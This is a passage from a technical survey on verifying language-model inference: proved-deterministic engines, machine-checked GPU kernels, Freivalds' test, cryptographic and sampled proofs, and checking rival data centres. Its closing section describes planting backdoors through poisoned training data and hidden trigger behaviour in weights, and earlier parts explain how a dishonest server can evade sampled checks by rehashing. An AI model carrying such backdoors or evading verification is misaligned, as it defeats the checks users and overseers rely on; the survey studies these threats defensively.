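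*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of small networks in C, cites earlier findings that automatic verifiers struggle with such programs and sometimes give wrong results. A proof about an inference program, even one in plain C rather than GPU code, will probably need a person or an AI system to guide it.

### Vosti, an engine proved deterministic

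In *Vosti* (September 2026), Qin, Du and colleagues built a complete inference engine that serves many users at once from a single GPU, and proved that the engine is deterministic.

Their definition of determinism compares any two runs of the engine with the same weights, software and hardware. Each run contains a request with the same prompt and the same starting state for random token selection. Everything else may differ, including other users' requests and the existing cache contents. The engine is deterministic if, for any two such runs, both requests get bit-for-bit identical logits and the same tokens at every position that both runs reach. An engine can meet this definition without finishing a reply, or even starting one.

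This definition also rules out one kind of leak between users. Because it holds whatever the other requests contain, nothing in them can affect the answer. They can still affect how long the answer takes, and the proof does not cover what someone might learn from that.

The engine reuses results from earlier requests, stored in a KV cache, so the proof has to show that reuse never changes an answer. It uses an invariant, a statement that is true when the program starts and stays true after every step. Vosti's central invariant is that every cache entry a request may read equals, bit for bit, the entry the engine would get by running the model from scratch on the text up to that point.

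Suppose one user's text begins "It is raining" and another's begins "It is late". Both requests read the same page of entries for "It is", and each has a private page for the rest. When the first user leaves, the engine may delete that user's private page but keep the shared one for later. Four rules preserve the invariant throughout:

- The engine finds reusable pages by hash, but then compares the actual tokens, so two texts with the same hash can't be confused.
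- Nothing may overwrite a shared page.
- The engine deletes a page only when no request is using it and no stored page continues its text.
- A request can reuse a page only in a later step than the one that computed it.

The SGLang bug that replaced "It is" with "I see" would break this invariant, so the proof would fail for an engine that contained it.

Vosti's engine is written in Rust, and a tool called Verus checks a proof about it. The proof treats each GPU operation as an unknown function that always returns the same output for the same input. It shows that the engine always gives each operation the right input, but it does not cover the arithmetic inside the operations.

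The second proof must show that the GPU kernels behave like such functions. Fast kernels often don't, because the batch can change the order in which they add numbers. Qin and colleagues wrote a verifier that compares two runs of the same kernel, one processing a token among many others and one processing it alone. For a matrix product, the verifier pairs the steps that produce the token's row of results. It then uses Z3, an automatic solver, to check that both runs combine the same numbers in the same order.

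Attention is harder to verify because the two runs may have different lengths. When the engine processes a whole prompt at once, the kernel may loop over later tokens that must not affect the current token. The verifier proves that these extra steps leave the current token's running totals exactly as they were.

To make this possible, Vosti chooses its kernels and their settings once, at startup, and never adapts them to the load. If it needs a setting outside the verified set, it stops with an error.

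**Tests against other engines.** Qin and colleagues also tested vLLM and SGLang in their default modes and in modes meant to make results repeatable. They varied the other requests in the batch, the size of the pieces in which the engine read a prompt, whether it read a token as part of a prompt or generated it, and whether it reused cached results. That gave 784 comparisons for each model. The table shows how many matched bit for bit. FA3 and Triton are two ways of running attention.

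| Engine and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, repeatable, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, repeatable, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, repeatable, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, repeatable, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

On Llama, SGLang's Triton version failed mainly because it uses different algorithms for reading a prompt and for generating tokens. Only 3 of those 384 comparisons matched. Every engine except Vosti had mismatches on Gemma. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and whether FA3 applies the window depends on the longest text in the batch. This also changes the order of the arithmetic, so one user's long text can alter another user's logits. Qin and colleagues caution that these mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since the two engines may not be designed for determinism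 this broad.

Vosti matched in all 784 comparisons on each of seven models, for a total of 5,488. These tests are useful even alongside a proof because they exercise the compiler and the chip, which the proof assumes work correctly.

Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes, though it processes prompts more slowly. Over whole conversations, it is slower than SGLang's repeatable modes and the default modes of both engines.

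The engine has 14,043 lines of code and 64,952 lines of proof, or 4.6 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio was about 27 in seL4's first proof, but seL4's developers proved functional correctness, which is harder. The GPU kernels add 3,028 lines of code.

Nobody has proved the kernel verifier correct, so it is part of Vosti's TCB. At 17,182 lines, it is larger than the engine. The TCB also includes the Triton compiler, the GPU, and 708 lines that state what the engine proof assumes about outside code.

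Another assumption is that the values attention reads never include an infinity or a "not a number". The kernel gives a weight of 0 to tokens it must ignore, which normally removes them from the sum. But 0 times infinity is "not a number", and adding that to the sum makes the whole sum "not a number". Vosti does not check for such values while it runs.

Qin and colleagues stress that determinism does not imply functional correctness. An engine that always returned all-zero logits would satisfy their definition, and so would one with Carlini's misplaced layers, since it would misplace them every time. The proof compares the engine with a from-scratch run that uses the same kernels, so a wrong formula in a kernel would affect both runs and go undetected.

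### Functional correctness, one operation at a time

Proving functional correctness requires a reference from outside the program. For GPU kernels, researchers usually take PyTorch's version of the same operation.

Most of these systems ignore rounding. VOLTA compares an optimized GPU kernel with a reference kernel, and a system from Gimlet Labs compares kernels with PyTorch programs, but neither models floating-point arithmetic. They can therefore treat a fast kernel as equivalent even if it adds numbers in a different order, but they cannot detect errors specific to floating point.

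Chatterjee and colleagues also tried to prove equivalence, using whole or real numbers, and succeeded for 14% of the KernelBench problems. They used Rocq to show that two mathematical formulas agree, and VerCors to show that a kernel matches its annotation. The method's weakness is that a language model translates the formula into the annotation. The researchers checked those translations by hand.

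One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong. The model rewrote max(0, x) as (x + |x|)/2, and Rocq accepted a proof that the two are equal. But the printed annotation and kernel both omit the brackets and read x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 when x = 2. This may be only a typing error in the paper. Even so, the kernel matches its annotation and the two formulas in the Rocq proof are equal, so both tools could accept their parts of the argument while the kernel was wrong.

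Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, closed that gap in October 2026 and used 32-bit floating point throughout. Their method works like this:

1. An ordinary program translates the PyTorch operation into Lean.
2. A language model writes a GPU kernel for the operation, with annotations for VerCors.
3. Another ordinary program translates the kernel into Lean, as if its threads ran one after another.
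4. An automatic solver called cvc5 tries to prove that the two Lean versions agree on every input. If it fails, a language model can try to finish the proof.
5. VerCors checks the kernel for data races and illegal memory accesses.

If either check fails, the first model sees the feedback and tries again, up to five times. Browne and colleagues ran this on 30 KernelBench problems with two models:

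| Problems solved, out of 30 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 30 | 18 |
| Safety | 23 | 23 |
| Both, for the same kernel | 22 | 11 |

Each model ran only once, so the results are weak evidence about which model is better. The problems were also chosen to be ones the translators could handle, so the success rates don't apply to GPU kernels in general.

Opus 5 proved equivalence for all eight matrix multiplications but safety for only five. In one case its first kernel was already safe, but VerCors could not confirm this until Opus 5 specified the array sizes and repeated them for each loop.

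One kernel written by Opus 5 mishandled negative zero. Floating point has two zeros, 0 and −0, which compare as equal, but 1/0 is infinity and 1/−0 is minus infinity. The problem ended with the function max(0, x), which Opus 5 wrote as "if x is less than 0, return 0; otherwise return x". Since −0 is not less than 0, the kernel returned −0 when given −0, while the reference returned 0.

Opus 5 used this form in its first three attempts, and the checker did not accept it. The model then changed the test to "less than or equal to 0". The new test agreed with the reference on every input, but neither the solver nor the model could prove that it did. The checker accepted a later version whose form was closer to the reference.

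This error would almost never change the text a language model produces. Ordinary tests would probably miss it because −0 rarely appears among random inputs and most comparisons treat it as equal to 0.

The GPT model failed all five attempts at softmax because of a similar detail. To find the largest score, it used a library function that ignores "not a number" (NaN) values, whereas the reference returns NaN if any score is NaN. Browne and colleagues count this as a genuine discrepancy. But a single NaN score also makes the sum that softmax divides by NaN, so every output should be NaN whichever function is used. An exact checker can apparently reject a kernel that gives the right outputs if it computes them differently from the reference.

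The translation in step 3 is valid only if the kernel has no data races, so an equivalence proof means little for a kernel that fails the safety check. This makes 22 a better measure of Opus 5's success than 30. The translator is also part of the trusted computing base.

The proof also assumes that the kernel and the reference use the same exponential function. Lean has no exact description of the exponential on an Nvidia chip, so Browne and colleagues treat it as an unknown function, and the proof holds whatever that function returns. When the GPT model swapped in a faster, less accurate exponential, the checker treated it as a different function and rejected the kernel. But if the reference runs on an ordinary processor and the kernel on a GPU, their exponentials may differ, and the theorem no longer guarantees equal results.

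The third assumption is that the solver, cvc5, gives correct answers. Lean checks the proofs that the language model writes, but the system accepts cvc5's answers without rechecking them.

Requiring exact results also limits speed. The reference for a matrix product fixes the order of addition, so a kernel that splits each sum among several threads would round differently and fail to match it. A production engine needs fast kernels, though Browne and colleagues were not trying to write them.

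### TorchLean, where the definition is the program

Browne and colleagues took their reference definitions in Lean from TorchLean, which George, Cruden and colleagues released in February 2026. People usually prove things about an exported copy of a network, and the copy may differ from the network that runs. TorchLean lets a developer write the network once, in Lean, and use that definition both to run the network and to prove theorems about it.

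This works because the definition leaves the type of number open. A layer might read

outputᵢ = bᵢ + Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + …

With exact real numbers, a layer's definition in TorchLean is a formula for use in proofs. With ranges in place of numbers, the same definition gives limits on the layer's output. To run the network, the developer can use IEEE32Exec, a Lean model of 32-bit arithmetic that specifies every bit, including −0, infinities and "not a number". George and colleagues proved that its basic operations return the exact result rounded once, as long as nothing overflows. TorchLean also makes each matrix's dimensions part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose matrices have incompatible dimensions.

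Running arithmetic this way is slow. In one experiment, a step in the search for a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long.

For speed, TorchLean can call GPU code from outside Lean. For each operation, its developers state the assumption that the GPU's result agrees with the Lean definition under listed conditions, such as the memory layout and the order of addition. They can test this agreement but have not proved it. According to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the GPU operations now come from LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library.

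The same page describes a newer theorem that bounds the rounding error of a whole transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model. The theorem assumes bounds on the weights and on the exact intermediate values. Of these results, it comes closest to bounding a whole language model's error relative to real arithmetic, but it covers only one block at a time.

If the program and the theorems use the same definition, they can't mismatch, but the definition can still be wrong. If someone defined GPT-2's normalisation by dividing by 767 instead of 768, as Carlini did, both would use the wrong formula.

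### The missing end-to-end proof

Nobody seems to have published a full proof of functional correctness, from the user's text and a weights file to the logits, for even a small language model. Vosti covers a whole engine but proves only determinism. Browne and colleagues prove functional correctness, but only for small pieces. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* generates a network's whole computation from Lean, with machine-checked gradient code. However, its proofs use exact real numbers, and it relies on a trusted compiler to produce the program that runs.

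Many of the parts needed for GPT-2 already exist. The 30 problems included matrix products, softmax and the GELU formula that GPT-2 uses, but not GPT-2's normalisation, a complete attention step or the token lookup. A full proof would also have to cover the code that splits text into tokens and loads the weights, and join all of these parts into one theorem.

A program that serves one user on an ordinary processor would avoid much of the difficulty. It needs no parallel threads, so it can't have data races, and its KV cache has no shared pages to protect.

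### Can AI-written proofs make one affordable?

Developers rarely use verified code in production because it still takes too much effort to write, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026). Language models are reducing that effort, but more for some parts of the work than for others.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes using AI provers on production cryptographic code. One prover, Aleph, proved two theorems about a short function that picks the smallest of several limits. In these proofs and some informal trials, AI handled routine logic and simple arithmetic well. People still had to write the specifications, choose the mathematical definitions and find the loop invariants (statements that are true each time a loop repeats). Two theorems are a small sample, and AI provers have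 probably improved since Aleph wrote those proofs in February 2026.

The specification is also still the easiest place to leave a gap. Lean correctly accepted the proof of one of Aleph's theorems, but the theorem, as printed, covers only calls that leave out an optional input.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, built a system in which an ordinary program writes the skeleton of each proof and leaves only the difficult gaps to a language model. They tested it on 148 changes that a compiler might make to a program, half of them valid. The system proved all 74 valid changes correct and found counterexamples to 73 of the 74 invalid ones. On problems that the model could also solve without a skeleton, the skeleton cut the average cost by 88% and the average time by 76%.

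Reusing proofs should also help. Browne and colleagues erased their library of proved facts after each problem, so the models proved the same fact about filling an array more than 50 times. Even so, the whole experiment took about 9 hours with Opus 5 and 14 hours with the GPT model.

A program like Cable's *qwen3.c*, which has about 1,000 lines, would need roughly 27,000 lines of proof at seL4's ratio of proof to code, or about 4,600 at Vosti's. The AI tool that Paraskevopoulou used for a compiler proof produced about 81 lines an hour. At that speed, the proof would take roughly two and a half days to two weeks. It could take much longer, because that tool had a human proof as a template and did not have to handle floating-point arithmetic.

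The work left to people also looks manageable. Karpathy's *microgpt* needs only about 60 lines to run a trained network, which suggests that a specification of the forward pass could be short enough for several people to check line by line. The main loops add up products or append to a cache, so their invariants are fairly simple. Splitting text into tokens would need a separate specification, probably a more awkward one, because it has to reproduce GPT-2's merging rules exactly.

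## Can a fast untrusted engine be used if its answers are checked?

A fast untrusted engine can be used for matrix products, because a small program can check a product with hundreds of times less work than it takes to compute it. The engine, its GPU and its driver can then stay outside the TCB, just as the search for a proof stays outside Lean's kernel. The rest of inference is harder to check. Methods that cover all of it take tens of times as much computation as inference, check only a sample of the work, or need someone else to run the model again.

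### Freivalds' test

Suppose an untrusted GPU receives two *n* × *n* matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test C without computing AB. The checker picks a vector *r* of *n* random numbers, computes A(B*r*) and C*r*, and accepts C if they are equal.

Computing *AB* in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, because each of its *n*² entries is a sum of *n* products. The test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes 3*n*² multiplications. When *n* is 4,096, that is 50 million instead of 69 billion.

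A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, then D = C − AB has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row *i* and column *j*. The test misses the error only if Dr is zero in every row, and for row *i* that means

D_i1 r₁ + D_i2 r₂ + … + D_in r_n = 0

Once every random number except r_j is fixed, at most one value of r_j satisfies the equation, because D_ij isn't zero. If each random number has S equally likely values, the chance of picking that value is at most 1/S. Running the test k times with fresh random numbers lowers this bound to 1/Sᵏ.

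The first layer of the thermometer network makes a small example. Let A have the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and let the columns of B be two pairs of readings, (3, 5) and (7, 4). The rows of the correct product are (−2, 3) and (2, −3), but the GPU returns (−2, 3) and (2, −2). With r = (1, 2), the checker finds

Br = (3 + 14, 5 + 8) = (17, 13)

A(Br) = (17 − 13, −17 + 13) = (4, −4)

Cr = (−2 + 6, 2 − 4) = (4, −2)

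The second entries differ, so the check rejects C. With *r* = (1, 0), it would have missed the error, because the 0 removes the second column from the product and both sides equal (−2, 2). Any *r* whose second number isn't 0 catches this error, so if that number is chosen uniformly from a million values, including 0, the chance of missing it is one in a million.

The GPU must return C before anyone reveals *r*. An attacker who knew that *r* would be (1, 2) could return (4, −4) as the second row, which passes because 4 − 8 = −4. The checker's source of random numbers is therefore part of the TCB.

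The test also needs exact arithmetic. It relies on A(Br) being equal to (AB)r, and rounding breaks that equality because the two sides round at different points. A floating-point engine that works correctly would therefore often fail. Allowing a tolerance would let it pass, but the test would then also accept any deliberate error smaller than the tolerance.

Checkers therefore use whole numbers modulo a prime, *p*. The modulus has to be prime for the argument about r_j to work. Modulo 8, for example, 4r_j = 0 has four solutions instead of one. The modulus also has to be larger than the range of correct results, or an answer wrong by exactly *p* would pass. The whole-number networks described earlier meet this condition easily if *p* is 2³¹ − 1, which is prime.

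### Slalom

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) builds an image-recognition system around this test. An enclave on an Intel processor controls the network and sends each layer's input to an ordinary Nvidia GPU, which returns the product of that input and the layer's weights. The enclave tests the product and stops if the test fails. Otherwise, it applies the nonlinear steps itself and moves on to the next layer. In one network, VGG16, the nonlinear steps made up only about 1.5% of the computation.

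Tramèr and Boneh multiplied the weights and inputs by 256 and rounded them to whole numbers to make the arithmetic exact, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. The enclave tests each layer twice, with random numbers drawn from about a million values. The chance that a wrong result passes these tests anywhere in a 50-layer network is less than one in 22 billion.

Freivalds' test saves no work when the GPU multiplies a matrix by a single list, because the test also has to multiply that matrix by a list. Tramèr and Boneh avoided this by doing part of the test in advance. Since the weights W don't change, the enclave can pick a secret random list *s* and compute t = sW once. When the GPU returns *y* as its value for Wx, the enclave compares s · y with t · x. For GPT-2's first feed-forward matrix, that takes 3,840 multiplications instead of 2.4 million. The enclave also holds only *s* and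 *t* instead of the weights, which reduced the memory needed for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB.

On 2018 hardware, Slalom ran VGG16 up to 20 times as fast as the enclave alone. The speedup was 6.6 to 14.4 times for the ResNet family of networks and 3.6 to 6.4 times for MobileNet, which does little arithmetic per layer. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so with checking, Slalom ran at less than half the GPU's speed. Those enclaves had only 128 MB of protected memory, so the figures are a poor guide to current machines.

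The same approach would work for a language model. Attention needs an extra step because its keys and values change with every token, but the checker can keep random combinations of them and update these as each token arrives. For GPT-2 small with a full context, the trusted processor would do roughly 4 million operations per token instead of 286 million. That count includes all the nonlinear steps and two tests of every product. The saving grows with model size, because doubling a layer's width quadruples the work of computing a product but only doubles the work of testing it. A slow, verified processor might therefore be fast enough to check a fast GPU's results.

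However, Slalom's processors exchange data after every layer, more than 50 MB per image for VGG16. That is practical inside one machine but not between a user and a distant server. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol for users with small devices. The client sends its query to two servers in a form that neither can read, then checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. For Llama 2 70B, the client needs 179 MB of storage instead of 140 GB, and the servers do no more work than in ordinary inference. The protocol assumes that the two servers don't collude.

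### The sum-check protocol

A cryptographic proof of inference lets one server show that a whole calculation is correct without the user following it layer by layer. Most such proofs for language models rely on the sum-check protocol, which SafetyNets also used. The protocol reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a polynomial's value at one random point.

For example, the thermometer network's first intermediate value, before the comparison with zero, is 3 × 1 + 5 × (−1) = −2. Suppose a server claims it is −1.

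1. Both sides turn each list into a straight line that passes through its entries at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The readings (3, 5) become a(x) = 3 + 2x, and the weights (1, −1) become b(x) = 1 − 2x.
2. The server sends a polynomial g(x) that should equal a(x)b(x), and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) is the claimed total. The true polynomial, 3 − 4x − 4x², adds up to −2. To support its claim of −1, the server has to send a different one, such as 3 − 3x − 4x².
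3. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 10. The server's polynomial gives −427, but a(10)b(10) = 23 × (−19) = −437, so the verifier rejects the claim.

Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so if the verifier picks *x* at random from *p* values, a false claim passes the check with probability at most 2/*p*.

Longer sums use more variables, one for each binary digit of a term's position:

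w = Σ f(x₁, x₂, …, x_v), with each x equal to 0 or 1

Each round replaces one variable with a random number and halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. *Range-Arithmetic* (Rahimi and Khalaj, 2025) shows how to write a matrix product as a sum of this kind.

After the last round, the verifier needs the values of the weights' polynomial and the activations' polynomial at a random point. Computing the value for the weights would require reading every weight, so the server publishes a short commitment to them beforehand. This commitment works like a hash but also lets the server prove the polynomial's value at any point. The activations came from the previous layer, so the claim about them becomes a claim about that layer. This continues back to the user's text, which the verifier already has.

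Rounding isn't an addition or a multiplication, so the server has to supply extra numbers. To round 37/8, Rahimi and Khalaj add half of 8 to 37 and divide the result, 41, by 8, which gives 5 with a remainder of 1. The server proves that 8 × 5 + 1 = 41 and that the remainder is between 0 and 7. Without the second condition, it could choose a false answer and find a remainder to match. For functions such as the exponential, many systems have the server prove that each pair of input and output appears in a table.

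The server can derive each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the verifier doesn't have to take part live. The result is a single proof that anyone can check later.

### Cryptographic proofs in 2026

These proofs now take much less computation to produce. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimated that producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved complete answers from GPT-2 at about 174 tokens a minute and from Google's Gemma 3 at about 86. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proving over several machines raised its speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

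Two systems from November 2026 handle larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) generated a proof for a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Across three models, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens on Sable's own whole-number engine. The ratio could be higher against a well-tuned commercial engine. One processor core can check a proof in 19 to 56 seconds. A proof covers every generated token, the random choices between tokens and the decision to stop.

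The other system is FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way for users to confirm that a response came from the model a developer claims, not one that a routing service or attacker substituted. It proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times.

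FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, so a company could use it for a secret model. Each Sable proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model. But FlashProve by default proves only one token per proof and doesn't check random choices.

All these systems prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Test scores changed less, with whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scoring within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general-knowledge and school-mathematics questions. This suggests that many of the changed tokens were harmless alternatives.

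The difference still matters for anyone who wants to serve users from an ordinary floating-point engine and prove the answers afterwards. If the two versions disagree on about one token in seven, they will almost certainly disagree somewhere in a 100-token answer, and the operator then can't prove that the whole-number model produced the floating-point engine's text. Sable avoids this problem by serving users the whole-number version.

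### Proving only a sample

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the work of proving by having the server prove only part of each calculation. They divide Llama 2 70B into 163 chunks. The server first commits to the values that pass between the chunks, which fixes them before it knows which chunks it will have to prove. The verifier then picks three chunks at random. The server proves those three plus the first and last, which tie the calculation to the user's prompt and the answer.

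Committing to the values and proving five chunks took 21 minutes, and checking the proof without the weights took 46 seconds. The whole-number calculation took 13.5 hours on a large server for a context of at most eight tokens, so the experiment shows that the method can run at this scale but not that it is practical.

A sample misses most isolated errors. If the server falsifies one of the 161 chunks open to random selection, three picks have a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of including it. The server can compute everything else correctly from the false values, so that no other chunk contains an error but the final answer is still altered. An even chance of catching the fault would require 37 independent audits of it, and a 95% chance would require 160.

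Freivalds' test and sum-check also use only a few random choices, but they catch almost every error because each choice combines all the numbers. One wrong entry in a matrix changes nearly every random combination of its entries. Picking chunks doesn't combine them, so a wrong chunk doesn't affect the proofs of the others.

Sampling can still deter a provider that expects to lose more from being caught than it gains from cheating. Lim and Yong calculate that, at a detection rate of 1.9%, the penalty would have to be about 54 times the gain even if someone audited every request. The chance of detection rises with the number of false chunks, reaching about 66% with eight false chunks and 20 random picks.

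The random choice of which chunks to check also has to come from outside the server. If the server derives it by hashing its own commitments, it can change a false value slightly and hash again until the sample misses the false chunk. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. With the settings for the 70-billion-weight model, the first attempt would usually miss the false chunk.

The check on normalisation accepts a small range of results, so the proved parts also allow small deviations. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Or Zamir in which deviations within tolerance at each layer steer a network's final output. Even proving every chunk would therefore not guarantee the exact answer. Lim and Yong measured agreement between the whole-number version and the original only for the much smaller TinyLlama, where the two picked the same top token about 85% of the time.

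Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) drop the arithmetic proofs in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Their server commits to all its intermediate values and reveals a few along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. But its security depends on a statistical observation that different models leave distinguishable traces, and on the failure of the attacks the researchers tried.

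### Checking by running the model again

Recomputation avoids cryptographic proofs altogether. In Verde, Arun and colleagues have a client give the same job to at least two providers. If their answers match, the client accepts the result. If not, a referee settles the dispute without running the whole model:

1. Each provider sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, in order.
2. The referee finds the first operation whose outputs have different hashes. Everything before it matches, so both providers agree on its inputs.
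3. The referee runs that one operation and rejects the provider whose output is wrong.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that the model does. An honest provider always wins a dispute. But if all the providers are dishonest, the client gets a wrong answer, and if they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute begins.

The method works only if honest providers get identical bits on different hardware. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of every addition. It made inference on a Llama model with a billion weights about 60% slower on an Nvidia A100. Running everything twice at least doubles the computation, and Arun's group estimates the total at less than ten times that of a single ordinary run. Unlike the cryptographic systems, Verde checks the floating-point calculation that the providers ran. Its referee would also suit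 formal verification, because it needs correct versions of single operations, and researchers have already proved some of these correct bit for bit.

As Solberg describes TOPLOC, published in 2025, the provider sends compact fingerprints of features of the model's activations, and a verifier with the same model recomputes them and tests whether they are close enough, without requiring identical bits. The verifier already has the whole answer and can process its tokens together, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. The result is statistical evidence, and some small deviations may pass. The verifier also has to trust its own complete inference engine.

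### Checking a rival's data centre

Governments that agree to limit AI development would face a harder version of this problem, because neither side would trust chips made by the other or reveal its own secrets. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system for this case. The paper is a working draft, and no one has built the whole system.

Simple devices on the data centre's network cables copy the traffic and produce signed hashes of it. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, while the data centre's owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose records at random. The owner brings those records into a sealed environment with no outside connections, where computers check them against the hashes and run the recorded work again. Only a report leaves the environment, in a format both sides agreed in advance. It could say, for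 example, whether the model was on an approved list.

The fast machines that repeat the work don't have to be trustworthy. Cankaya limits the critical parts to minimal devices that hash data, compare results or control what information leaves. Each country can build its own versions, and the two sets check each other, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust. Guards and inspectors still have to make sure nobody rewires the devices or adds a hidden cable.

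Random checks work better here than in Lim and Yong's protocol because a useful violation would probably involve many requests. If inspectors check one record in 1,000 and a country runs 1,000 forbidden requests, the chance of catching at least one is 63%, and with 3,000 requests it is 95%. A faulty chip or a software bug could also cause a mismatch, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise a cheater could blame a malfunction, or an innocent malfunction could wreck the agreement.

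### What each method leaves in the trusted base

| Method | Still trusted | Cost | Calculation checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | Enclave and its maker, checker, nonlinear code | Over half of the GPU's speed in 2018 | Whole-number version |
| Sable, FlashProve | Verifier program, cryptography | 41 to 95 times inference | Whole-number version |
| DeepProve | Verifier program, cryptography | 86 to 174 tokens proved a minute | Whole-number version |
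| Seal, Then Sample | As above, plus an outside source of random picks | 21 minutes to prove 5 of 163 chunks | Sampled parts of a whole-number version |
| Verde | Referee and at least one honest provider | 2 to 10 times inference | Floating-point run, bit for bit |
| TOPLOC | Verifier's own engine and hardware | A faster rerun of each checked answer | Floating-point run, approximately |
| Cankaya's design | Small devices on each side, physical security | Target below 10% of the hardware's cost | Random records of the actual run |

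For someone who owns the hardware, checks like Slalom's look like the best match for a small verified core. They remove the GPU, its driver and its matrix library from the TCB for correctness, and the checking takes a smaller share of the total computation as the model grows. A user of a remote service can't check every layer this way, so they must choose between a cryptographic proof, which takes a lot of computation, checking a sample, which can miss errors, and trusting a second provider.

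All of these methods also require a correct checker, and the checkers are mostly unverified. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that their protocol is sound, but they only tested the programs that carry it out. Verifying a checker should be easier than verifying a fast engine, since a checker needs no batching or shared caches and can run slowly. But its specification would be almost as long, because it has to describe the same network. A checker that used the wrong weights for layers 10 and 11, as Carlini's program does, would reject every correct engine and accept one that made the same mistake.

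## What is lost when training stays outside the verified core?

When training stays outside the verified core, verification does not guarantee anything about how the network behaves, because training determines which function the verified program computes. A few hundred documents planted in the training data can change that function, and so can an ordinary reward scheme without any attacker.

### What the exclusion gains

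Suppose an attacker takes complete control of the computers that train a model. If a verified program later runs that model and reads only numbers from training, the attacker can only choose those numbers. They can't use them to take over the server, copy other users' prompts or mix up their conversations. The same limit applies to ordinary bugs in the training software.

Whoever chooses the weights still has a lot of freedom over what the network does. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, an essay that applies Ken Thompson's compiler attack to neural networks, argues that networks execute code even though they look like tables of numbers. It compares them to the output of movfuscator, a tool that rewrites any program using only MOV, the processor instruction that copies data. The rewritten program does the same job as the original, so nobody can tell what it is for just from knowing that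 it only copies data. Likewise, an inference program that only multiplies and adds can carry out whatever procedure the weights encode, including one that treats a particular input differently.

Faults in training matter more when other software acts on the model's answers. If an agent passes those answers to a command line, a fault in training can lead the model to output a command that deletes files, even though the inference program meets its specification.

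### A compiler without a checker

Engineers often use tools they don't trust because a small checker can test the results. seL4's developers compile their kernel with GCC and then prove that the machine code matches the source. Lean can check proofs from any source, and Freivalds' test can check matrix products from any GPU. In each case, someone specified beforehand what counts as a right answer, so the checker can reject a wrong one.

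Like such tools, training turns source material, here the examples and the training recipe, into something a machine can run, the weights. But training examples fix the answers only for the inputs they contain, whereas a C program has a definite meaning for every input. A checker that compared the faulty thermometer network with its training examples would have accepted it, because the network got every one of them right.

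Developers of language models write guidelines on how a model should behave, which people and programs use to rate its answers. But these guidelines are in ordinary prose, and no proof checker can check whether a model's several billion weights satisfy a paragraph about honesty.

Rob Wiblin suggested a way round this in an interview included in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). Two rival governments could each inspect a model's training data, then train the model from scratch and check that they get the same weights, much as several people can compile the same source code and compare the results. Carl Shulman, who researches advanced AI's effects on governments, thought this too optimistic. People have planted flaws in open-source projects, where anyone could read the code. Inspectors might miss such a flaw even with a record of every change and every meeting,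 although a cheat is more likely to slip up when more is recorded.

Retraining would catch someone who substituted different weights. It wouldn't catch anything hidden in the training data, because both governments would reproduce it exactly. They would also have to use the same training software, or software that rounds identically and starts from the same random weights. This rules out a direct equivalent of Wheeler's double-compiling test, which relies on two correct compilers producing programs that do the same job. Two correct training programs usually produce networks that give somewhat different answers, so a mismatch would not reveal a backdoor.

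### Why not verify the training program too?

Training is hard to bring into the verified core because it takes so much computation and data, and the result depends on both. The amount of code isn't the obstacle, since Karpathy's *microgpt* fits both training and inference into 200 lines.

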